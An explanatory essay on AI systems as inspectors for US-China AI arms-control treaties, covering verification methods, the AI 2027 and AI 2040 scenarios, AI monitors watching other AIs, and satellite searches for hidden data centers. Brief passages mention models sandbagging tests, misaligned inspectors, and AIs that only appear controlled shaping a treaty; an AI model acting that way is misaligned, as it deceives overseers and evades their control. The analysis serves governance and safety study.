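# AI as the Inspector in Scenarios of AI Arms Control

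## What does verifying an arms control deal involve, and what could an AI inspector do?

In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons that each could otherwise build. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union checked their nuclear agreements from a distance with satellites, sensors and interception, methods that arms controllers call national technical means. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provided for on-site inspections, and the START treaty of 1991 came with a verification protocol of some 500 pages.

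No comparable treaty exists for artificial intelligence. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither measure includes verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). That same month, 22 political leaders signed a declaration asking the United Nations to consider a body that could verify compliance. Neither of the two leading AI powers signed it, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). For now, verified AI treaties exist only in research proposals and written scenarios of the future, and in some of those scenarios AI systems do the inspecting.

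The inspecting state checks compliance, and the host state owns the sites, chips or models under inspection. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state has both roles.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that verification serves to detect violations, deter them, and let honest states show that they are complying. It compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both states prefer mutual restraint to none, but each will hold back only if it can detect cheating in time to respond. How much verification a treaty needs depends on how much a secret violation would harm the other side. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them, whereas states spent decades on the verification problem before agreeing to the Chemical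 Weapons Convention. A treaty on advanced AI would probably need extensive verification, since states would sign it because they thought the technology decisive.

### Declared and undeclared activity

An inspecting state has to establish that the activity which the host has declared keeps the rules, and also that the host has left nothing relevant out of its declaration. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break this into four questions:

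- Did the host really do what it declared, or did it submit a false record?
- Does the activity, honestly declared, keep the rules? (A host might openly list its training data and hope that nobody spots the forbidden biological sequences in it.)
- Did the declared chips also do other work, off the books?
- Does the host own chips that it never declared?

The inspecting state needs good answers to all four, because a host that wants to cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to expose it. If inspectors would catch a false record, a forbidden dataset or an off-the-books job 90% of the time, but a hidden data center only 20% of the time, then the treaty's real detection rate is about 20%. (A cheat could also spread small violations over several routes. The remedy that Baker and colleagues suggest is to set the threshold for each check lower than the treaty's own limit.)

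Undeclared activity is harder to verify than declared activity, because a state can't demonstrate that it has no secret laboratory the way it can demonstrate a capability. Inspectors can still limit what a secret project could do, because computing power is finite. If a state owns 100,000 AI chips and inspectors can account for all the work of 97,000 of them, a secret project has at most 3,000 to run on. This limit holds only if the total is right, and a smuggling route or an unknown chip factory would make the total too low.

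How the other parties respond to a violation is separate from verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, reports apparent violations and leaves punishment to states.

### Why missiles are easier to count

A missile is a large object with one purpose that inspectors can measure, whereas an AI chip can do permitted and forbidden work equally well. Satellite images show roughly how big a data center is, but not what it is computing. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even a person standing next to a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. A developer may also be able to split one large training run, the process that produces a model, into a thousand small jobs in different buildings, none of which looks unusual.

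Software is also easy to copy, so deleting a model, unlike cutting up a missile in front of witnesses, proves little if someone may have kept a copy. This is why most proposals focus on chips rather than data or algorithms. Chips are physical and countable, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

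The rules themselves are also hard to write. The parties want to forbid dangerous AI, but nobody can measure danger well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore uses a proxy, a limit on the amount of computation that goes into a model. Inspectors can check this limit, but it allows more capable models each year as algorithms improve. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by a US-Chinese team (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), treats turning a political goal into a checkable claim as a problem in its own right.

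Experts disagree widely about how far technology can close these gaps. The UN board reports a range of estimates for verification features built into chips, from one that they would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to one that they are impossible. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful, and think states could verify rules on data centers within a few years of serious effort, partly with devices outside the chips. These are all judgments about equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet.

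### Proving a limit without showing the code

The evidence that would settle most of these questions is secret. Sharing information that proves compliance may also weaken the state that shares it, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. The tradeoff is older than AI. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors in part because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him.

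A made-up case shows how the conflict works for AI. A treaty forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The host declares a run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

That is under a third of the limit. But the inspecting state has only the host's word for the number of chips and days, and it does not know whether the run started from scratch or continued from a model that had already used most of the allowance. To check, it would want the code, the data and the intermediate copies of the model, and to rerun parts of the training. The host will reasonably refuse, because handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, means handing over the model itself.

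Cryptography offers a way to approximate what both sides want. In outline:

1. While training runs, trusted hardware in the host's data center produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings computed from the code and data, which reveal nothing about them but which altered code or data would not match.
2. Later the host sends the real material, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both states have built and both guard.
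3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the earlier commitments.
4. A program that both states have read in advance reruns samples of the work and adds up the operations.
5. One word leaves the building: "under" or "over".

The host can tolerate this arrangement because a pass-or-fail answer leaves hardly any room to smuggle out a secret. Both states still need assurance about the equipment. The inspecting state needs to know that it reports truthfully (authentication), and the host needs to know that it leaks nothing (certification). No such neutral data center is in operation. Recent chips offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on data neither can see, but the UN board also warns that this feature would probably not withstand every attack a state could mount.

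A fixed program can add up operations, but checking some other rules takes open-ended testing. To find out whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, or whether an odd-looking experiment was a step toward a forbidden system, an examiner has to try one thing, look at the result and decide what to try next. Baker and colleagues note that either humans or AI agents could do this testing inside a protected system, and that humans pose the greater confidentiality problem. A person who has spent a week with a rival's source code will remember some of it, whereas the two states can erase an AI when it has finished. That is probably the best reason to use an AI for the job. Another reason is that the world has millions of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues conclude that human inspectors could not fully examine them all at frequent intervals.

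### Four roles, and what each asks the parties to trust

An AI inspector is an AI system that the parties rely on for its judgment, and not only its computing speed, when deciding whether one of them is complying. The term covers different jobs, some of which require much more of the two states than others.

The least demanding role for an AI inspector is intelligence analyst. The AI searches satellite images, electricity data, shipping records and intercepted messages for signs of chips that the host never declared. The host doesn't have to agree to this. Only the inspecting state has to trust the AI, and its own experts can check the findings. But if that state wants to accuse someone of a violation, publishing the evidence may expose how it was collected. Without the evidence, other countries would have to rely on a rival's software.

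An examiner of models tests a model that the host has handed over, checking for forbidden abilities or for aims that the developers did not intend. The inspecting state must trust that this is the model the host actually uses, and that neither the host nor the model has gamed the test, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on it). The host also needs to trust that the examiner takes nothing away. Interpretability, which means reading a model's aims and knowledge from its internal workings, would help, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges current techniques inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party.

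An AI inspector could also work inside a data center, following its activity in real time through logs, sensors and the code of individual jobs. Harack and colleagues consider human visitors to a data center fairly harmless because they see little except the layout and the hardware. An AI inspector lacks that advantage, since it is useful only if it has access to the computations themselves. The host has to let a system that its rival may have built run beside its most valuable secrets. The inspecting state has to depend on readings from a building whose doors, staff and power supply the host controls.

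An enforcer acts on what it finds. It might switch off chips or refuse permission for a training run. The most ambitious version is a treaty-enforcing AI, which both parties build together and instruct to carry out the treaty above all else. Officials can discard an analyst's mistaken report, but an enforcer's mistake may do damage before anyone has reviewed the decision, so both states must trust its aims as well as its accuracy. Baker and colleagues are wary even of simple verification devices that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action.

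No design removes the need for trust altogether. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists what the parties to a verified treaty must still take on faith, including the first declarations of how many chips exist, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the standards of evidence, and the other side's willingness not to use inspections for spying. An AI inspector would change what it means to trust the inspectors, but the parties would still have to take most of the other items on faith. The AI inspector might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers never intended, a risk that human inspectors don't pose in the same form.

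A more modest use of AI is to design verification equipment. This differs from all four roles because the parties can check the AI's product, so they need not trust the AI. Suppose an AI designs a better network tap, a device that records the traffic between chips. Engineers from both states can read the design, build the tap together in an older and simpler chip factory, and test it until they are satisfied. They can't check an AI's verdict on whether a rival's model is safe in the same way. The distinction is less clear for cutting-edge chips. Nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished one without destroying it, so if an AI had designed it, the parties would again have to trust the AI.

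### What a scenario is evidence of

Most writing about AI inspectors in action comes from scenario forecasts and wargames. A scenario forecast narrates a future step by step, often with dates. In a wargame, people play the governments or companies and respond to one another's moves, so they face opponents with their own ideas, which a lone author does not.

Scenarios serve different purposes. GO-Science, the UK government's science office, built the five contrasting futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* from six major uncertainties so that officials could test policies against each one. The essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends that researchers do the same, arguing that neither expertise nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027* to describe where events might lead, but it presents the successor, *AI 2040*, as "a recommendation,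 not a prediction".

A story of this kind can test whether the steps of a plan fit together. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail this test when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they work. While drafting its own scenario, the group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI reached a certain level. It noticed that much of the technology to verify the pause would not exist by then, so it added an earlier crash program to develop it.

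That episode also shows the limit of the method. Adding the crash program to the story fixed the plot, but it was no evidence that a real one would succeed. Likewise, when an AI inspector performs well in a story, its competence is the author's assumption. Adding detail makes this problem worse, because it makes a story more vivid but less probable. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, there is about a 35% chance that all ten will come true. Readers can probably learn more from a failure in a story than from a success, since an author who wants a treaty to hold controls both governments and can make it hold.

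## Which published scenarios rely on AI to verify a treaty?

In two long scenarios, AI systems help check a treaty between the United States and China. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), the two countries race, fail to agree on inspections, and sign a treaty only once they have superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), they sign years before superintelligence. Human auditors and monitoring equipment check compliance at first, and AI systems join in later.

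Both scenarios come from the AI Futures Project, and four of the first scenario's five authors also wrote the second, so they are weaker evidence than two groups reaching the same idea separately. The contrast between them is more useful, because the second scenario, a recommendation rather than a forecast, puts the treaty before superintelligence, when AI could do much less of the verifying.

### AI 2027: four ways to check, but no deal

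*AI 2027* is a story about a race between OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent, which is about six months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and gave it two endings. The race continues in one, and OpenBrain slows down in the other, more hopeful one. In the hopeful ending, American and Chinese negotiators discuss a deal in December 2027. Around this time, AI does all the coding and most of the intellectual work in OpenBrain's safety research, and people stay involved because they do not fully trust it. Kokotajlo and colleagues weigh four ways of verifying a deal in an appendix.

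Intelligence agencies could use spies, hacking and satellites to look for a large training run. The paper calls this the most vulnerable option because the other country could train its model on a hidden server and guard the secret tightly.

The paper describes a compute moratorium as the most reliable option because it is so simple. Both countries switch off their AI chips, and inspectors only have to confirm the chips are off. It is also extremely costly, and each side would assume that the other had kept a few hidden clusters running. The paper suggests such cheating might be tolerable for a while, because a cluster with 5% of the earlier computing power can do research at roughly 5% of the earlier speed. A year of cheating would therefore yield about 18 days of progress. Over a longer period, the advantage would go to whichever side was better at smuggling and spying.

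The weaker side might worry sooner than that. In the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2026. If the United States had half of the rest, and each country hid 5% of its chips, the secret American project would be more than three times the size of the Chinese one.

Monitoring hardware would let the chips keep working. Each country registers its most advanced AI chips with the other. Each chip sits in a secure box with a device that checks whether the chip's work complies with the treaty and reports to the other country. Both countries help design the devices and supervise their installation, and inspectors return regularly to look for tampering. The design follows FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a 2024 proposal that the AIs in the story have developed into a plan.

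Hidden clusters would matter less here than under a moratorium, because the large monitored data centers would still be running. A small secret project could not keep up with those data centers, even if they began with safer and less capable models. The authors conclude that a fairly aggressive version could work if each side let the other in.

Here AI only designs equipment, which engineers from both countries can check. But much of the confidence in the scheme also comes from the AIs, which the scenario says "seem confident" it could work. OpenBrain's own staff don't fully trust their AIs on safety research, and Chinese negotiators would have even less reason to trust an American AI's opinion of a lock on Chinese chips. They would have to test the equipment themselves, and there isn't enough time for that in the story.

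AI-powered lie detection would be the simplest option to use, if it worked. Each side would ask the relevant members of the other's government whether they were violating the treaty. Today's lie detectors are poor, but the authors think AIs doing research at superhuman speed might solve the problem. They expect the main obstacle to be political, since politicians don't want technology that would make it harder for them to lie, and previous lie detectors were "complete security theater".

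A government that planned to cheat could also get past a working lie detector by keeping its plan from the officials who take the test. A foreign minister who had never heard of the secret data center would pass without lying. The test would therefore have to include the people who build data centers and buy chips, and the inspecting state would need some idea of who they are.

The December talks fail because neither side believes the available mechanisms can guarantee honesty. This is plausible given the four options. The countries could begin a moratorium almost at once, but they would have to give up the most. They would give up less with monitoring hardware, but someone would still have to build it and fit it to the chips.

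Both endings reach a treaty, in 2028 in the hopeful branch and in 2029 if the race continues, but only after superintelligence exists. The superintelligences help settle the treaty's terms. The mechanism, described in another appendix, is Consensus-1, a new AI that both sides design together to replace the systems they had.

*AI 2027* argues that building an AI to verify a treaty will be easy once researchers know how to control systems much smarter than themselves, because a company that can make a superintelligence follow the company's own rules can also make one follow a treaty. But not knowing how to control superintelligence is one of the main reasons to want a treaty, so this form of verification becomes available only after much of the danger has passed or already caused harm. AIs that only appear to be under control would also be well placed to shape the treaty to suit themselves.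 *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, summarizes the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

### AI 2040: human auditors first, AI later

*AI 2040* has six authors, including Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on the earlier scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but the deal delays it until 2040.

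Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story assumes the government does what the authors recommend. A contributor to the scenario explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this assumption applies only to the United States. Other countries behave as they normally would, which includes trying to thwart America when that serves their interests. In the story, China signs because it shares the United States' fears about losing control and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

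The second reason is weaker than it looks. It gives China a motive to sign, but it also requires the United States to give up a lead, which happens in the story because the president is wise enough to do it. China would also lose that motive if it expected to catch up.

The two countries make the deal in 2029, about a year before AI could take over all the coding at an AI company. The deal is meant to benefit each country even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can, so neither has to trust the other.

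To achieve this, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories, run by companies such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, can make them. Auditors in the factories check that the chips go only to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in giant data centers that are hard to hide, and the two governments trace the rest through sales records, finding nearly all of them by the scenario's estimate. They then move the chips into licensed data centers, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can see that the monitoring equipment is in place and has not been tampered with.

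AI has little to judge at this stage. The proposed equipment would limit how much data can move between racks of chips, wipe their memory from time to time, record their traffic, and rerun a sample of the work to check for the same result. Ordinary programs can do all of this once people have agreed on the rules. Engineers haven't finished building the equipment, and the contributor thinks that would take another year or two.

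The plan also reduces the number of secrets that inspectors could steal. Under a policy called Total Research Transparency, companies publish their algorithms, mainly to remove the incentive to race for better ones. A host that has already published its algorithms loses less when a foreign auditor sees them, so it can prove compliance with less risk to its secrets. The models' weights and the customers' data would still need protection.

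The same openness would help a hidden project, which could use the published algorithms without doing the research. The reviewer who wrote *Plan A by AI 2040* considers transparency a great goal if governments can suppress hidden projects, but has become more nervous about whether they can. The reviewer also expects the leading AI companies to dislike losing market share, and the American government some of its ability to dominate the world.

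In the 2030s, AI systems do much more of the monitoring. The two countries limit how capable an AI anyone may train, and they raise the limit together. In the middle of the decade, they pause it at roughly the level of the top human experts and use AIs at that level to work on making more capable ones safe.

By 2032 there is far more to inspect, as the treaty allows the United States 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It also confines AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all the parties monitor too. Human auditors could visit such places and take samples, but they could not follow the activity in any detail.

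Under the plan, nobody assumes that the new AIs are safe. They run in data centers whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people at the doors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each AI does and refer anything suspicious to human monitors. Other people and AIs attack the security to find its weak points.

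Much of this monitoring is meant to protect people from AI, not to let one state check on another. But it also helps with the second purpose, because a government that wanted to exceed the ceiling inside a monitored data center would have to get its work past the other country's AI. *AI 2040* comes no closer than this to describing an AI inspector inside a rival's data center.

Using several AIs with separate origins makes sense if they fail in different ways. If three monitors each miss 10% of forbidden actions and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same action only 0.1% of the time, but if they share a blind spot, three may be hardly better than one. Total Research Transparency could make shared blind spots more likely, because companies that use the same published methods may well build AIs with the same flaws. The authors expect many AIs of similar strength with different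 goals, and the reviewer puts the chance that they are right at about 70%.

Lie detection also appears in *AI 2040*, with better results than in *AI 2027*. Detectors that work on AIs become reliable in 2037, and *AI 2040* expects reliable detectors for humans as well. A leader who refuses the test would then need an excuse, which makes the treaty more stable. *AI 2027* expected politicians to simply resist. That may still be the better guess for the early years, because a refusal looks suspicious only after other leaders have accepted the test.

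The reviewer worries that an AI that wrongly believes its aims match those of humans would pass a lie detector because it isn't lying, just as an uninformed foreign minister would. The reviewer sees about a 70% chance that lie detection will become reliable in time to be used as the plan proposes. Even on the plan's schedule, the AI lie detectors arrive eight years after the treaty begins, so they could help preserve it but not start it.

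In about 2040, once governments are very certain that the AIs share human aims, they give the AIs what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents still make everyday policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup. *AI 2040*, like *AI 2027*, ends with AI enforcing the peace. The main difference is that in *AI 2040*, people give AI that power only after about eleven years of inspections and safety research.

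### How likely the authors think it is, and what could break it

The AI Futures Project calls the scenario "plausible enough to aim for" and the "least bad plan we currently know of". In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says he expects a president to face the decision in 2028 or 2029 and does not think the problems will be solved in time. The reviewer is somewhat more hopeful, calling Plan A "a good deal more realistic than most people think", but notes that many uncertain choices by governments would have to go right.

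The Astral Codex Ten contributor expects the agreement would eventually fall apart if the parties did nothing with it. START and its successor, New START, lasted for decades before tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Neither agreement broke down because inspectors couldn't detect cheating. The United States left the Iran deal while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. A perfect AI inspector would not have saved either agreement, so a treaty on AI can't rely on one alone.

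A collapse might also leave the world in more danger than before. Plan A allows computing power to keep growing while holding back the research that would turn it into more capable AI. Tom Davidson criticizes this part of the plan and compares the extra chips to dry tinder, because both countries could use them to race much faster if the deal ended. The reviewer is not sure that speed is what makes such a race dangerous, and expects people to know more about making AI safe by then. The plan also relies on each country's ability to destroy the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down, a threat the reviewer did not know how to assess.

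The arrangement depends on dangerous AI needing many chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. This commenter wanted strict limits on what researchers may share, with American and Chinese officials and researchers permanently present in each other's AI laboratories. Another commenter pointed out that both governments would then know about the algorithm, and that either could run it in secret.

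The authors delay such a discovery. In their story, most AI progress comes from adding chips, and the treaty deliberately holds back better algorithms. But Astral Codex Ten's contributor accepts that once someone can train a dangerous AI on an ordinary university's computers, a deal that needs no trust becomes impossible. Inspectors would then have to watch people and ideas instead of buildings.

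AI might do much of the monitoring under Plan S, an alternative scenario in which nearly all AI development stops for an unspecified period. AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, which makes progress at least ten times slower. The reviewer doubts that a ban and a taboo would be enough, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be blurred, and expects such a slowdown to require "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance".

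More advanced AI would be better at this surveillance, so governments would have to wait until AI was capable enough to enforce the ban. If they waited too long, the dangerous systems might already exist. The reviewer thinks the period in between is probably short and that it would be hard to impose the ban within it.

### Slower futures, and the origin of the idea

These stories all assume that AI keeps improving quickly. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also includes a set of assumptions in which AI reaches a hard ceiling after companies have used up the good data on the internet. In that future, AI handles narrow tasks well but struggles with complex jobs that take many steps.

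In such a world, AI could probably still sort satellite images for a human analyst, but it could not examine a rival's model in a long, open-ended way. States would also have less reason to want a treaty against superintelligence. The rapid adoption of coding agents in early 2026, which Astral Codex Ten credits *AI 2027* with predicting, does not fit these assumptions well. The assumptions are still a useful check on the other scenarios, because the same progress that makes AI dangerous enough to need a treaty also makes an AI inspector possible.

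The idea of using AI to ensure compliance with such agreements is older than all of these scenarios. Carl Shulman's paper *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) discussed arms control in a world where AI might begin to improve itself very quickly, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considered treaties between the holders of powerful AI.

*Freeing Thucydides*, in a passage quoted by the reviewer of Plan A, explains why AI might be attractive for this purpose. A rising state may sincerely promise not to abuse the power it will have in ten years, but it can't bind its future self. Its rival, with no way to enforce the promise, may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Inspections don't solve this because they reveal only what a state is doing now. A powerful AI that neither government could overrule might enforce the promise later.

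The reviewer notes that AI's enforcement abilities would be "pretty weak" when Plan A needs the deal to start, and would grow afterwards. In both scenarios, AI enforces the agreement only after it becomes very capable. The December 2027 negotiators therefore have nothing they trust to enforce a deal, while the governments in *AI 2040* start with human auditors and simple equipment.

| Scenario | Date of the deal | AI capability then | AI's role | Who builds the verifier | Outcome |
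|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, December 2027 talks | No deal | AI does all the coding and most of the intellectual work in OpenBrain's safety research | Helps design monitoring hardware; might make lie detection work | Both countries would design the hardware together, using an AI's plan | The talks fail |
| *AI 2027*, both endings | 2028 or 2029 | Superintelligence | Helps settle the treaty's terms and enforces them | The two sides and their AIs, working together | Human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power |
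| *AI 2040*, start of the treaty | 2029 | About a year short of automating all coding at an AI company | Small; human auditors and monitoring equipment do most of the checking | Each country has to be satisfied with the equipment in the other's data centers | Both countries keep AI below a shared ceiling |
| *AI 2040*, mid-2030s | Same treaty | Level of top human experts | Watches other AIs and alerts human monitors | AI companies in different countries | A pause for safety research; AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037 |
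| *AI 2040*, handover | Same treaty, about 2040 | AI that governments are very certain shares human aims | Controls nuclear weapons and prevents coups | Researchers, with help from earlier AIs | Superintelligence follows soon afterwards |

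## Can AI find secret AI projects from satellite images and other intelligence?

The auditors in *AI 2040* can inspect only the data centers they know about. A government that meant to cheat would put its chips elsewhere, so the other side also has to search for undeclared sites. An AI can help with this search using satellite images, records and intercepted messages.

AI already does parts of this work. It would probably help a state find a secret data center on the scale of today's largest, but it would be much less help in finding the same chips spread over many small buildings. Even if the software is very good, a flagged site usually won't be enough evidence for the inspecting state to accuse a rival of breaking the treaty.

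### From a photograph to a suspect

To find a hidden data center in China, the United States would start by collecting evidence of what a data center needs or gives off. Satellites photograph buildings and measure their heat. Electricity data shows where power is going. Construction permits, customs records and chip makers' sales ledgers show what people have built, shipped and bought. Intercepted messages might show that someone is hiring chip technicians in a town with no known use for them.

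Software then searches the images for possible data centers. The best sign is cooling equipment, since chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat that must be removed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, calls cooling the key feature that separates data centers from other buildings and says detection is infeasible without such a feature.

The next step is to compare sources. A warehouse with rows of chillers on its roof may be a cold store, but probably isn't if it draws fifty times as much power as other cold stores and customs records show servers going to a shell company at the same address. Human analysts then take the strongest cases and decide whether to get sharper pictures, recruit an informant or ask the host country for an explanation.

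AI is most useful today for going through images. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, took over part of Project Maven in 2023. Maven's software flags objects such as vehicles for analysts. The IAEA has worked on software that helps inspectors review footage from its cameras in nuclear plants. In both cases, people know what the object looks like and have many pictures of it to train the software on, but nobody has a large collection of pictures of secret AI data centers.

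In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists proposed "inspections without inspectors" for nuclear weapons, in which satellites and AI would do much of what inspectors did on the site visits that states no longer allow. The proposal relies on some cooperation from the state being observed, and a state hiding a data center would try not to cooperate.

Some of the best public work on AI data centers comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the power, computing capacity and cost of the largest sites. It uses satellite images, permits and its knowledge of how companies build data centers, and people on its team check every data point. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author contributed to the Epoch project, warns against relying only on permits and company publications. It recommends satellite images as an independent check on both and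 as one of several tools for monitoring a future agreement.

Epoch mostly studies companies that aren't hiding, and its estimates are still rough. It estimates a site's power from the number, diameter and footprint of the cooling units, but TechSpot reports that the result can be off by up to a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans spin. A site estimated at 100 megawatts might use between 50 and 200, enough for roughly 40,000 to 150,000 H100s.

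That is the error in measuring sites the researchers have already found. There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how often analysts, human or AI, would find a data center that a government had tried to hide. To get one, a government could hide a few data centers on its own territory and see how many its analysts found without help.

### Why most alarms would be false

No measured rates exist, so this example uses hypothetical ones. Suppose the inspecting state has a list of 1,000 candidate sites, five of which are secret AI data centers. Its software flags 90% of the secret sites and wrongly flags 2% of the others, which would be impressive.

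- True alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alarms: 995 × 0.02 ≈ 20
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 ÷ 24.4 ≈ 18%

The software classifies about 98% of the sites correctly, but more than four in five of its alarms are false because innocent sites far outnumber secret ones. Catching every secret site would raise the share of real alarms only to 20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 82%, or about one false alarm for every 4.5 real ones.

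The inspecting state also doesn't know whether the host has any secret sites. A host with none would set off about 20 alarms, and a host with five would set off about 24. The number of false alarms would vary by four or five between surveys by chance alone, so the state could not tell from the number of alarms whether the host was cheating.

A second test helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the state runs one with the same error rates on the 24 flagged sites and investigates only those flagged again. About four secret sites and 0.4 innocent ones would remain, so 91% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the state would miss about one secret site in five instead of one in ten. If it instead ran both tests on every site and investigated any site flagged by either, it would catch 99% of the secret sites, but only 11% of its alarms would be real.

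*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this kind of layering to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid parts of one slice cover the holes in another. The comparison assumes that the methods have different weaknesses. Checks of cooling and electricity use, an obvious pair, both depend on the building using a lot of power, so both might flag an aluminum plant and miss a small data center. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that power monitoring, like cooling detection, becomes less effective as sites get smaller. A sales record or an informant would add more, because any error would have a quite different cause.

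So an alarm from the software justifies looking again, but not accusing anyone. A treaty could make this easier by giving each side the right to visit suspicious sites at short notice. Visiting 24 sites is practical, but about 20 of the visits would find nothing, and the host would soon complain that the inspectors were there to spy. States may also hesitate to use such a right. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

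A dispute over Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia gives some idea of what might follow an alarm. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. According to C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, Megaspeed's ownership is complicated and its owners may have ties to China. *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports the suspicion that some of its chips ended up in China. Nvidia replied that it had visited Megaspeed's sites repeatedly and found the chips where they were supposed to be.

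The records look suspicious, but Nvidia found nothing on its visits. It's hard for an outsider to know whether to believe the records or Nvidia, particularly since Nvidia sold the chips. A better pattern detector would not settle the question. Under a treaty, the two sides would be governments, and the inspecting state might have to choose between ignoring evidence like this and acting on it.

### The missing 1.5% in AI 2040

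The treaty in *AI 2040* depends on finding the world's AI chips, because it begins by moving nearly all of them into monitored data centers. *AI 2040* estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. It expects the largest data centers to be too conspicuous to hide, and sales records to lead to most of the rest.

The easy part of this search is made easier by the fact that a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. But this mostly helps China find American chips. The United States would have to search in China, where leading companies have close ties to the government and outsiders can see much less.

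A supplement to the scenario estimates how much AI computing power China would get without the United States finding unambiguous evidence. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the US government also carries out its part of the plan well. The 80% confidence interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, *Plan A*, quotes this range and gives the supplement's median as the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. A reply points out that the median doesn't account for the chance of catching the project later.

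The 98.5% figure therefore seems to come from the pessimistic end of the range. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the missing 1.5% would be about 3 million.

The amount of electricity a secret project would need depends on the age of its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and that computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. The H100 dates from 2022, so if the trend holds, chips from 2028 would do about 17 times as much computing per watt.

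| Hidden computing power | H100-equivalents | Power, if all are H100s | Power, if all are 2028 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the world's total | 200,000 | 260 MW | 15 MW |
| The supplement's median | 1.5 million | 1,950 MW | about 115 MW |
| 1.5% of the world's total | 3 million | 3,900 MW | about 230 MW |

A power draw of nearly 2,000 megawatts would be hard to hide, but one of about 115 megawatts would be easier. The *Mechanisms* report says that secret generation on that smaller scale may be possible, noting that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A state could also hide the chips in a steelworks that already uses a lot of power.

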